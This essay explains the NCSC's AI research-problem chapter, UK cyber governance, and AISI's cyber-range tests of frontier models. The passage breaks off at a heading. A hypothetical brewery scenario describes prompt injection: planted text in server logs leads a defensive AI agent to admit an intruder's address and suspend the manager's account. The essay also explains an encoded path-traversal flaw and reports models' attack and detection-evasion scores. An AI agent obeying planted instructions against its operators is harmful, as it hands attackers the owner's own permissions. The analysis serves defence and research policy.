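# The AI Chapter in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's Research Problem Book

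## The National Cyber Security Centre and the basic terms

In October 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added a chapter on artificial intelligence to its research problem book, a public list of cyber security questions it wants researchers to work on. Two writers who sign as Paul J and Brad A wrote the chapter and introduced it with the claim that a revolution is under way where AI and cyber security meet.

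### An adviser inside an intelligence agency

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British agency that gathers intelligence from communications. George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced the plan in November 2015, and the centre began work in autumn 2016. Until then, a business that wanted official help had several bodies to choose from. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, lists four whose work went into the new centre: GCHQ's information security arm, the computer emergency team CERT-UK, an assessment unit also within GCHQ, and the cyber side of the body that protected national infrastructure. Osborne wanted the centre to draw on GCHQ's secret expertise and also have a strong public face. This combination still shows in small ways, such as blog posts that omit their authors' surnames.

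The UK government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016) lists four jobs for the NCSC: studying threats and sharing what it learns, helping organisations protect themselves, responding to serious incidents, and building up the country's cyber security skills and research. A problem book fits best under the last of these. Ministers also made the NCSC the lead technical authority, responsible for the technical content of all the cyber security advice the government issues. It is not responsible for anyone's network, so a company still carries the risk of running its own systems. Only a small number of the most critical organisations get tailored help.

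The NCSC's work during the pandemic gives a fair picture of what it does. According to its *Annual Review 2020* (2020), its staff supported more than a million of the health service's internet addresses and reported over 160 serious weaknesses. The health department had signed a direction consenting to the checks. An inspector with statutory powers would presumably not have needed that consent.

The NCSC leaves inspection and punishment to regulators. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists twelve that enforce the UK's main cyber security rules, each in its own sector. For instance, Ofcom covers internet exchange points and domain names, while Ofgem and the energy department share responsibility for electricity in most of the country. The NCSC told businesses at an event that it is not a regulator and has no interest in enforcement, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *NCSC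 insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*. Richard Horne, its chief executive, called this a deliberate choice that keeps industry's trust and encourages companies to share information. A company that has just found an intruder in its systems is more likely to call an adviser than someone who can fine it.

The NCSC's advisory role still overlaps with regulation. Under the UK government's *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, GCHQ is the national point of contact for the security of these systems and must co-operate with the enforcement authorities; the NCSC does that work on its behalf. The NCSC also wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of principles for operators of essential services, and officials at the event discussed strengthening its status. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the companies it covers to report more kinds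 of incident to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time, with an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The Bill was not yet law in late November 2026 and was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If it passes, the NCSC will learn of more incidents because victims are legally required to report them, regardless of their opinion of the NCSC.

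Government responsibility for AI safety testing largely sits with the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, who also gives no surname. She said this in a 2026 interview with Grant Powell of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. The NCSC works with AISI where cyber security is involved, particularly on models with hacking ability and on how well a model's guardrails hold. AISI has hired its own specialists from industry and academic laboratories, in machine learning and in fields of risk such as biology.

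For example, AISI found that two models could break through the hardest simulated network it had built, and on 1 December 2026 Peter Haigh responded in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarised the NCSC's advice to IT teams, which was to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

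The two bodies' work overlaps. They wrote a joint post on how defenders can use AI, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers announced that both were helping to work out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Neither body could do that alone, because it requires knowledge of how the models behave and experience of handling a live emergency.

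### One flaw, from discovery to repair

One invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A small software firm sells a web server, the program that sends a page when someone's browser requests it. A brewery uses the server to publish price lists and take orders.

The server should send visitors only the files in its public folder. In a file name, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so the program refuses any request that contains them. But a browser can also send characters in coded form, as a percent sign followed by a number, and the programmer mistakenly made the program check the name before decoding it. A visitor who sends the dots in code therefore gets past the check. The server then decodes the name and sends whatever file the visitor asked for, even from outside the public folder, including the one that holds the password to the brewery's customer database.

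That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. It has been there since the programmer wrote the line, whether or not anybody has noticed. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. This one is easy to exploit, because it takes only a single request with the dots encoded. Many other flaws never lead to an exploit, because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code or can do nothing useful there.

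Suppose a researcher reading the code notices the order of the steps and privately tells the firm. The firm swaps them round and releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Customers who are slow to install it are worse off for a while, because anyone can now compare the old version with the new one, see which lines changed and work out the exploit. The brewery's IT manager reasonably wants to try the patch on a spare machine before installing it on the one that takes orders, and can't do that until after the weekend.

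The brewery's risk from waiting depends on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw once it becomes public. Kate told Powell that the time between disclosure and attack was already shrinking and that AI is highly likely to shorten it further. Installing the patch on Monday closes the hole, but if somebody copied the password file on Saturday, the manager still has to change the password and check what the intruder did with it.

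Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 no longer does. New Zealand's cyber security agency, which has the same name as the British one, pointed out in *Frontier AI* (2026) that such models have shown they can discover vulnerabilities in software products. The researcher in the story could therefore be an AI model.

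More exactly, it could be an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot given the faulty lines might point out that the steps are in the wrong order, but it would do nothing further. An agent with the goal of reading the password file could install the server on a test machine, send it requests, read the replies, and alter the requests until one worked. It would then have an exploit as well as a vulnerability. If the goal were to fix the server instead, the same agent could write the patch.

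Researchers should not test such an attack on a real brewery, so they use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence. A range modelled on the brewery might hold a copy of the web server, with the customer database and an office network behind it. AISI tested seven large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, on long sequences of attack in two ranges it had built. Success on a range is good evidence that a model can combine the steps of an attack, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a given company, because test environments inevitably differ from working ones, as Kate also told Powell.

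### Attack, defence and target

The phrase "AI and cyber security" runs together three questions, and the answer to one is often little help with the others.

One is how much AI helps an attacker. In the story, this is the chance that someone with a capable model finds the flaw before the researcher does, or turns the patch into an exploit before Monday. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, NCSC analysts judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI already. The uses they listed, all of which predate AI as activities, include studying victims, looking for vulnerabilities, deceiving staff, writing simple malware and sorting through stolen data. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but is unlikely to change their goals much.

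How much AI helps defenders is a separate question from how much it helps attackers, even when both use the same model. The brewery's manager could have the model search for the flaw or watch the server's logs for odd requests. But an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again, while a defender who blocks the wrong machine stops the beer going out. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a similar warning from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, a rising score on an attack range is not enough to predict how much AI will help defenders, and defence has to be measured separately, including the harm caused by its mistakes.

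AI systems themselves also need to be secured. If the brewery puts a chatbot on its website, an attacker can target the chatbot without using AI. *AI and cyber security*, the NCSC's February 2024 guidance for managers, warned that AI systems have new kinds of vulnerability on top of the standard ones. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning), or place text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction (prompt injection).

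This heading can be applied too broadly. Kate told Powell that most recent incidents described as "AI supply chain attacks" were traditional software compromises in which attackers took advantage of enthusiasm for AI and poor security practice. Someone who steals the chatbot's records through the old file-name flaw has attacked an AI product, but the lesson is about handling file names rather than about AI.

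The distinction is harder to draw if the brewery, after its bad weekend, buys an AI agent to guard the network at night. In July 2026 Futurescot reported on an NCSC vision of using such agents in national cyber defence. The brewery's agent reads the server logs and has permission to cut off machines, suspend accounts and change the rules about who may connect. An intruder sends the web server a request containing a few sentences of plain English, claiming that a certain internet address belongs to the brewery's security contractor and telling the agent to let it in. The intruder also claims that a thief is using the manager's account and tells the agent to suspend it. The server logs the request, as it does every request, and the agent reads the log and carries out the instructions.

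The brewery was using AI to defend itself, and the intruder made that AI the target. This also seems to be a case of AI helping an attacker, although one could quibble that the intruder brought no AI of their own. Once they had captured the model, they were using it inside the network with the brewery's own permissions.

The three headings are not very useful for sorting incidents, since one event can fall under all of them. They are more useful as questions, because the brewery would look at something different for each. A manager who treated the agent as a target would ask why it mistook a line in a log for an order. Kate explained to Powell that large language models do not fundamentally distinguish data from instructions, so there is no neat patch like the one that fixed the web server. She named two partial remedies, which are filtering what the agent reads and dividing the work among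 agents with different levels of privilege.

The agent's value to an intruder depends on how much more they could do with it than without it, which its list of permissions largely shows. One capture does not show that the agent was a bad purchase, because the brewery also needs to know how many real intrusions the agent would stop on other nights.

The agent's permissions also involve a trade-off between how useful it is in defence and how much harm an intruder could do with it. An agent that can only write a report for the morning is nearly harmless if an intruder takes control of it, but it is not much use during an attack at night. The power to cut off machines makes it both more valuable and more dangerous. The brewery could require a person to approve each action, which would slow the response, but this helps only if the person understands the request. Kate compared approval without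 understanding to the way people ignore terms and conditions.

If the intruder had instead guessed the password to the agent's control panel, the brewery would have lost the same defender and suffered the same damage. But the method of entry would not have been specific to AI, and a longer password would have prevented the attack. The official response would change less than the diagnosis. The NCSC might help in either case if the incident were serious enough, while AISI would have more reason to take an interest in the version with the planted text. Under the present rules, none of the twelve regulators would have a role unless the company supplied something like water or power.

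## The AI chapter and the problem book it joined

The brewery's manager has to decide how much power to give an agent that might mistake a line in a log for an instruction, and nobody yet has a good general rule for deciding this. Problem books collect questions like this one, which people have to answer before the research needed to answer them well has been done.

The NCSC had published the announcement of its AI chapter by 22 October 2026. Paul J and Brad A open the announcement by saying they believe the latest frontier models are changing what attackers and defenders can do. They refer readers to the NCSC's recent publications on the subject. They also cite a warning that AI is increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats, issued by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

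That is weak support for the word "revolution". GCHQ belongs to the Five Eyes, as Martin noted when he reported on the warning, so the NCSC is largely citing itself and its partners. Anyone who already doubted its judgement would want outside evidence. But the case for the research doesn't depend much on the word. Even if AI helped attackers only modestly, the NCSC would have to advise companies on whether to let an AI agent guard their networks, and would need to know how to test one. The word matters more for priorities, because researchers who take it literally may drop other work the NCSC wants done, including work on the rest of the book.

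### From 2020 to the AI chapter

The NCSC first published a research problem book on 27 March 2020. The timeline in its review for that year describes the book as showing the sort of research problems that occupied the NCSC. The timeline in the NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) records the launch of a research problem book on 24 August 2023, this time to set out where cyber security needs cooperative research over the next five to ten years. The NCSC seems to have moved from describing its own work to asking for help with it, but two one-line entries are weak evidence for this.

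A chapter on hardware followed in early December 2023. The NCSC's *Researching the hard problems in hardware security* (2023) introduced it as the book's "next chapter", which the NCSC hoped would inspire research on the topics with the biggest impact. An automated alert picked up the post on 11 December 2023, and a copy from the following month gives the earliest plausible date, 1 December. A news aggregator holds two copies with earlier dates, 21 June and 28 July 2023, but it collected them more than a year after the post was published. Both dates also fall before the August launch, and the annual review's timeline has no hardware entry on either.

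On the chapter's page, the NCSC explained what it meant by "hardware", which people in the field often pair with "firmware", the software built into a device. "AI" needs a similar explanation because it covers three separate questions in cyber security.

The horizon of five to ten years looks awkward for AI because the Five Eyes agencies expected change within months. A doctoral student who starts on a question in autumn 2026 will probably finish around 2030, and any finding about how often one model obeys planted text will be out of date long before then. Other questions should last longer. People buying AI agents in 2030 will still want to know how to estimate, from a limited test, how an agent will behave when somebody is trying to fool it. Since models are replaced so quickly, it makes sense to choose questions that don't depend on any one of them, but this isn't obviously a reason to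 give up on slow research.

### One entry, worked through

The Sociotechnical Security Group, an NCSC research team that studies people and technology together, wrote its own problem book. *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book* has no date but cites a government survey from 2020. It is for current and future research partners in universities, industry and government, and includes an email address for anyone with ideas.

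The group posed nine problems. They concern how businesses weigh cyber risk against other risks, what to do with security data, recovery from a breach, workplace culture, complex systems, usability, uncertainty, the protection of ordinary people, and incentives. For each problem, it described the difficulty and explained why an answer was important to the NCSC.

That explanation is the more unusual part, because a researcher can learn from it what the NCSC would do with the result. The group was interested in recovery from breaches because it hoped that more resilient companies would need less direct government support. It was interested in usability because it wanted to give developers general advice they could relate to. Both reasons help an academic decide what to deliver, though they might not be exciting. For example, a paper showing that staff dislike long passwords is of little use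 to someone who has to tell developers what to build instead.

Of the nine problems, Problem 7 is the closest to the AI chapter's subject. Its headline question is "How can we reason effectively about cyber risk in conditions of uncertainty?" The group pointed out that people have to make decisions about new technologies while the technologies and society's uses of them keep changing. Some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. The group singled out AI as an area that needs new approaches to risk and governance, and asked how anyone can trust intelligent technologies "using their own, emergent, decision processes". It also asked how to gain confidence in today's design decisions and how to stop assuming that the future will be like the past.

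Suppose the supplier tests the brewery's agent on a large sample of log entries containing planted instructions and finds that it obeys one in 10,000. An intruder can easily send the web server 10,000 requests, each with a different planted instruction. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. The intruder will do better still if they learn from their failures or find a kind of wording that the supplier never tried. The manager therefore can't rely on the supplier's past sample to predict how the agent will behave when somebody deliberately picks the hardest cases.

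The figure also doesn't show why the agent obeyed. A programmer could find the web server's flaw by reading the code, but nobody wrote down the rule the agent uses to tell an order from a log entry, so nobody can inspect it in the same way. This is roughly what the group meant by an emergent decision process. If the supplier later replaces the model, the manager has to decide how much of the old test still applies.

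It is much less clear what would count as an answer to Problem 7. The group wanted strategies, tools and mindsets that help people anticipate change, and almost any thoughtful work could offer one of those. This was partly intentional, because the group did not want to prescribe solutions and hoped to attract people from many disciplines. A statistician, a philosopher and an engineer could all work on Problem 7 as it stands, whereas a question about error rates in agents that read logs would have suited only one or two of them. But the question is so broad that nobody can tell when the problem is solved, or even whether it is getting smaller.

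AI comes up in one other of the nine problems, where the group asks what machine learning might add to the analysis of security data. The list therefore covers AI as a tool for defenders and as something to secure. None of the nine is about what attackers would do with AI, a subject Paul J and Brad A raised in their first sentence six years later.

An entry from the later book is more developed. *Can ChatGPT solve NCSC's hard problems?* (timb-machine, 2026) reproduces it to see how a chatbot would respond. The question is how to make assessments of a system's security more data-driven. The NCSC reviews other organisations' designs as a service, and relies on a small number of experienced security architects to judge whether a design is good enough. Demand for these architects will always exceed supply, and none can keep up with every attack method. The NCSC wants a more rigorous approach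 that a larger workforce could apply, and perhaps software that automatically checks designs against known threats.

The NCSC then divides the question into seven strands, so that a specialist can take up one without solving the rest. One covers describing a system in a form that software can reason about. Others cover how well security products work, the risks that users add or remove, the value of independent layers of defence, and realistic simulation of attacks. Another would bring all this together for the person who has to accept the risk.

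The remaining strand is about measuring how hard it would be for a researcher to find a vulnerability in a given piece of software. The NCSC reasons that a product with no known flaws may just be one that nobody has examined. AI makes this difficulty harder to measure because it depends on who is searching. A score calibrated on human researchers in 2023 would overstate a product's safety once attackers have models that can search as well. AI can therefore change this problem even though it falls well outside the AI chapter.

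The entry ends with a statement by Carolyn A, an NCSC chief engineer who helps defend the centre's own systems. She relies heavily on her own judgement and on advisers, because there is little good data on whether a system's protections are sufficient. Ideally, she would have tools that automatically alerted her when attackers had changed their methods and put her systems at risk. Such a tool is a far better target than anything in Problem 7, because somebody could build it and Carolyn A could tell them whether it worked.

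### Textbooks, guidance and grants

A problem book contains questions and the reasons its author wants them answered. Several other kinds of document cover the same subjects, and the brewery's agent could appear in all of them.

A survey of knowledge would explain what researchers have already learned about using AI to read logs. CyBOK's *AI for Security*, a guide from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge project, summarises the state of the field to help readers decide whether AI suits a given problem, and describes common pitfalls. By contrast, Dongol and Raad (2024) wrote in *VeTSS Problem Book 2024* that they focused on what they wanted to achieve, not on what the field had already achieved. The CyBOK guide also mentions open research areas, such as how well a model performs when new data drifts away from the data it learned from. But a reader looking for what to work on next would have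 to pick such questions out of a survey, and would not learn who wanted them answered.

The manager has to act now, so the NCSC has to give some answer in its official guidance even where evidence is thin. It advised managers to treat security as a core requirement throughout an AI system's life, not only during development. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether this particular agent should be able to suspend accounts at three in the morning. In a problem book, the NCSC can admit that it doesn't know. Its Sociotechnical Security Group wanted answers to several of the group's problems so that the NCSC could write better guidance.

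A problem book need not offer money, set conditions for the work or, as funding calls usually do, impose a deadline. Dongol and Raad set no timescale for projects, and they warned against using their list as a set of criteria in the long term, because it was certain to have missed some problems and the community would raise new ones. But they expected researchers to cite it when applying to funding bodies. The brewery's supplier might likewise use the NCSC's list to argue that its testing project deserves a grant, but it would still have to find a funder.

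### Who chooses the questions

The authors of such lists find their questions in very different places, and this affects what the lists are good for.

Dongol and Raad wrote their list for VeTSS, one of four research institutes linked to the NCSC. VeTSS deals with verification, which means checking, often by mathematical proof, that software does what its designers specified. Dongol and Raad consulted the verification researchers who would do the work, and grouped the results under six themes, from writing good specifications to keeping proofs valid when programmers change the code. Researchers know which problems are ready to be tackled, but they may also favour the ones they enjoy, and they are unlikely to conclude that their own field should shrink.

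The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025) supports a new policy that engineers should consider security from the very start of a project. The ministry had neither the capacity nor the expertise to investigate all the difficulties itself, so it put four problems to suppliers in industry and academia. The problems are how to train people, how to work when engineers can't share everything they know, how to think about security before a design exists, and how to keep a platform secure over decades of service.

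The ministry could not always disclose the background to its problems, and the NCSC must have the same difficulty. A researcher who knows the question but not the incident behind it may produce a good answer to a slightly different problem. The ministry made this a research topic, asking how it could give suppliers enough evidence to build secure systems without revealing anything useful to an adversary. The NCSC's signed statements may help a little, as when Carolyn A describes her working day without naming any threats.

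In the United States, the government paid outsiders to choose the problems. The National Academies produced *Cyber Hard Problems* in 2025 with support from the Office of the National Cyber Director, though the report does not necessarily reflect that office's opinions. The National Academies define a hard problem as an unsolved one where progress would make a significant difference to security in practice. They judge that human or social factors and misaligned incentives often cause or prolong such problems. An independent committee can say this about its sponsor more easily than an agency can say it about itself. But a committee doesn't have to act on the results, so it has no one who, like Carolyn A, can say what they would do with an answer.

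Another way to find research problems is to start from the literature. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes how a team identified more than 9,100 sources on AI security since 2020 and looked for what was missing. The team found five gaps, including ways to guarantee the integrity of the data that AI systems use, and the security of the infrastructure beneath AI agents. This method is good at catching subjects that no agency has thought to ask about, but counting papers can't show which gaps exist because the question is dull or hopeless. An agency, in turn, can ask for something that researchers worked out years ago. The two methods would probably work best as checks on each other.

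The lists also differ in where they put AI. Dongol and Raad gave it no theme of its own because, they said, it arises in all of them. They asked how to specify what an AI model guarantees, how to verify AI components in systems that must survive failures, and how AI could help write code and proofs. RISCS, the NCSC-linked institute for sociotechnical security, lists AI under future risks and resilience on its *Problem Page*. None of the Ministry of Defence's four problems is about AI.

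Dongol and Raad's approach has some merit, because the NCSC's question about measuring how hard flaws are to find now depends heavily on AI, and a separate AI chapter could obscure this. However, a separate chapter is easier to find, especially for a machine learning researcher who has never thought of their work as cyber security and would not read entries about system assessments or hardware. Prompt injection also doesn't clearly fit in a list organised around older technology. The NCSC could get most of both benefits by giving AI a chapter and revising the older entries that AI has changed.

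Dongol and Raad also define progress unusually clearly, using a nine-level scale for verification techniques. Level 1 covers the basic principles of proof. At level 5, researchers verify an isolated example of industrial strength in laboratory conditions. At level 8 they verify a system in actual use, and at level 9 they keep the proof sound as that system changes. Moving a technique from level 3 to level 5 is definite progress, even if verification as a whole remains unfinished. Problem 7 would have been more useful with a similar scale for AI defenders, which might run from a handful of planted messages, through a cyber range, to a live network with an adversary on it.

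### Do lists steer research?

Dongol and Raad described the NCSC's problem book in passing as a high-level tool for discussing topics within the organisation. They contrasted it with a problem book on critical national infrastructure and a report on secure hardware, two documents from sister institutes that people use to direct research in those areas.

The remark deserves some weight because the NCSC sat on the institute's advisory board and was among the expert reviewers of the book, so somebody there presumably read the sentence and didn't object. But it is only a parenthesis in an introduction, written two years before the AI chapter, and Dongol and Raad were not trying to measure anyone's influence. It also fits poorly with the NCSC's stated hope of inspiring research on hardware. Perhaps the NCSC intended the problem book for outsiders and found that its own staff made more use of it.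 That would still be useful, because an organisation that has agreed on what it doesn't know can ask its partners for more specific help.

The Ministry of Defence's basic case for publishing was that nobody can investigate a problem without knowing that it exists. But it also explained why knowing might not be enough. Security design research is slow, suitable participants are hard to recruit, and researchers struggle to get access to the ministry's processes or those of its suppliers. The ministry judged the UK's ability to tackle its problems to be weak.

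Even when researchers do respond, they may change only how they describe their work. Dongol and Raad hoped their book would help people "understand, improve and deliver the impact of their existing work". That is a reasonable aim, but an applicant can also paste a listed question into a grant proposal for a project they would have done anyway. An outsider could not distinguish this from real influence, because the proposal would still cite the list and the paper would still address the question.

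Researchers in some American programmes had stronger reasons to follow a list. The National Security Agency (NSA) has defined five hard problems in the science of security, and since 2012 it has funded research at university centres it calls lablets. If lablet researchers work on the hard problems, the funding is enough to explain it, so the programme can't show what effect a list would have without funding.

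*C3E Challenge Problems* (Wolf and Goff, 2024) describes a smaller scheme that attaches challenge problems to a series of government-backed workshops. The problems are meant to fill a gap in near-term research and encourage researchers to publish on something the government needs. The 2013 problem was to use DNS data, the records of computers looking up internet addresses, to discover infections by skilled, persistent intruders. Later problems dealt with ransomware and attacks on machine learning. Problems of this size are much easier to judge than Problem 7, because the organisers can check within a year or two whether anyone has published a method and whether it works. But they suit only questions that somebody can state that precisely, which may not be possible for every important question about AI.

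The longest record is less encouraging. A US federal research council issued the original list of hard problems in the mid-1990s and updated it about ten years later; the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) gives the years as 1995 and 2005, while the National Academies project page has 1996 and 2006. The next update came some twenty years later, and the committee still found many hard problems to describe. Whether the lists influenced research needs to be tested separately from whether security improved. If incentives keep many of these problems going, as the committee believes, a list could steer research perfectly and leave security much as it was. A company that loses nothing when its customers' data leaks has little reason to adopt a better method, however good the research behind it.

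Counting papers would be a poor test of the AI chapter's influence on research. The Lancaster team's 9,100 sources suggest that AI security was a busy field before the chapter existed, and the number of papers on almost any question in it will probably grow. A better test would compare the NCSC's questions with similar ones it left out, and check whether the researchers who took up its questions had previously worked on something else. Even this test would overstate the chapter's influence if the NCSC had picked questions that were about to become popular anyway.

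The NCSC could address that by drawing up more questions than it needs, publishing a random half and releasing the rest a year later. With only a few dozen questions, the result would be noisy, and the NCSC would have to spend a year withholding questions it wants answered. That delay would be hard to justify to anyone who agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that there is little time.

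## How far AI has strengthened attackers

Whether there is so little time depends on how much AI has already helped attackers, and people who argue about this often measure different things. Some measure capability, which is what a model can do in a test. Some measure uplift, which is how much a model helps somebody who is actually trying to break in. Others count attacks. A model could defeat every network in a laboratory but add little to a gang that already gets in by phoning the help desk and asking for a password. A model could also help that gang a lot without changing the number of attacks nationally, if the gang used the time it saved to choose richer victims.

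To call the change a revolution, at least on the attackers' side, someone would have to connect all three. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Frontier models can carry out, unaided, attacks on company networks that used to take skilled people.
2. Real attackers have such models, or soon will.
3. Attackers who use them achieve much more than they would have done otherwise.
4. Successful attacks therefore become much more frequent or more damaging.

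There is very good evidence for the claim about what models can do now but almost none so far that attacks have become more frequent, although there are reasons not to draw strong conclusions from that lack of evidence.

### What a model can do in a test

AISI has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced that month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level exercises, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

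An exercise like this tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to complete dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the range was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

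Within weeks, a newer version of the same model did better and also solved a range called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those results and some for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including the division of the network into three separately administered parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that guards individual machines. AISI did not plant a route in. It gave each model a machine with access to the network but no login, told it to take administrative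 control of the research systems, and gave no further help.

AISI announced the outcome on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin (2026) gave the counts for each model in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | – |
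| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The table leaves out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which infrastructure problems ended early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

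Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve attempts only about one time in 20, so the real rate is probably higher than that. The evidence about networks in general is weaker, because all 23 successes were against the same one.

How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its ranges before. Nobody had planted weaknesses in the network, so a model that only recognised familiar ones would have found little to exploit. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

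The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' use for hacking. Automatic protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to alerts. One of Windows' own protections was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. Zorz reported that AISI had also set up the range's router incorrectly, which let the models skip the intended stage of breaking into the outermost machines before reaching the protected systems. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with some access to a network than of how it would get in from the internet.

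The lack of a defender probably matters more than the router. A security team monitoring the network would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra. The brewery has no security team, so if its manager leaves at five on Friday and returns at eight on Monday, nobody looks at the network for 63 hours, which is longer than the median run by either model.

The effect of some other differences is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and uses no cloud services, so a real network might confuse a model more. But Zero Energy also has no staff to deceive and no old, forgotten servers, both of which usually help intruders. KBY Technologies quoted AISI as describing the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

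Irregular, an outside company that tests the security risks of AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This differs a little from AISI's result, although AISI also described its range as hardened. Either "hardened" covers a wide range of defences or the favourable conditions on Zero Energy made a real difference. In Irregular's exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection it scored 52 per cent, barely above the earlier model's 51.

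The last two figures have received too little attention. If models are getting much better at breaking in but no better at hiding, then a company that monitors its network keeps a large advantage over one that doesn't, and tests without defenders will make the threat look more uniform across companies than it is.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. It labels each of its short exercises with the time an expert would need, then estimates the length of exercise that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes.

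In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

When AISI left models out one at a time, the doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on any one model. The bigger weakness is that only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the exercises can no longer measure how much further its ability extends. Experts also attempted only a little over a third of the exercises, and AISI relied on estimates of how long the rest would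 take.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement between two teams on roughly five months makes the direction of the trend more credible. Neither figure is a forecast, and neither can be assumed to hold for defended networks, because AISI's exercises are short, self-contained puzzles.

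Anthropic's description of Mythos as a leap also invited some suspicion, since the company was describing its own product. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is a useful check. It gathers the public evidence available by 11 June and separates finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, since the word "hacking" covers both.

On exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error runs from three to 13 months, but even three months would be a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum, and partly to results from an early version of Mythos.

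It is unclear how much Anthropic's Mythos model has improved the ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use, and nobody tested whether an older model with the same budget would have found many of the same flaws.

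Only curl, a widely used program for transferring data, allows a nearly fair comparison, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so this result isn't conclusive for ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was mainly better at judging which were serious and at avoiding false alarms. That could still matter a good deal to an attacker who has to choose which of many suspected flaws to pursue.

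### Whether attackers can get hold of it

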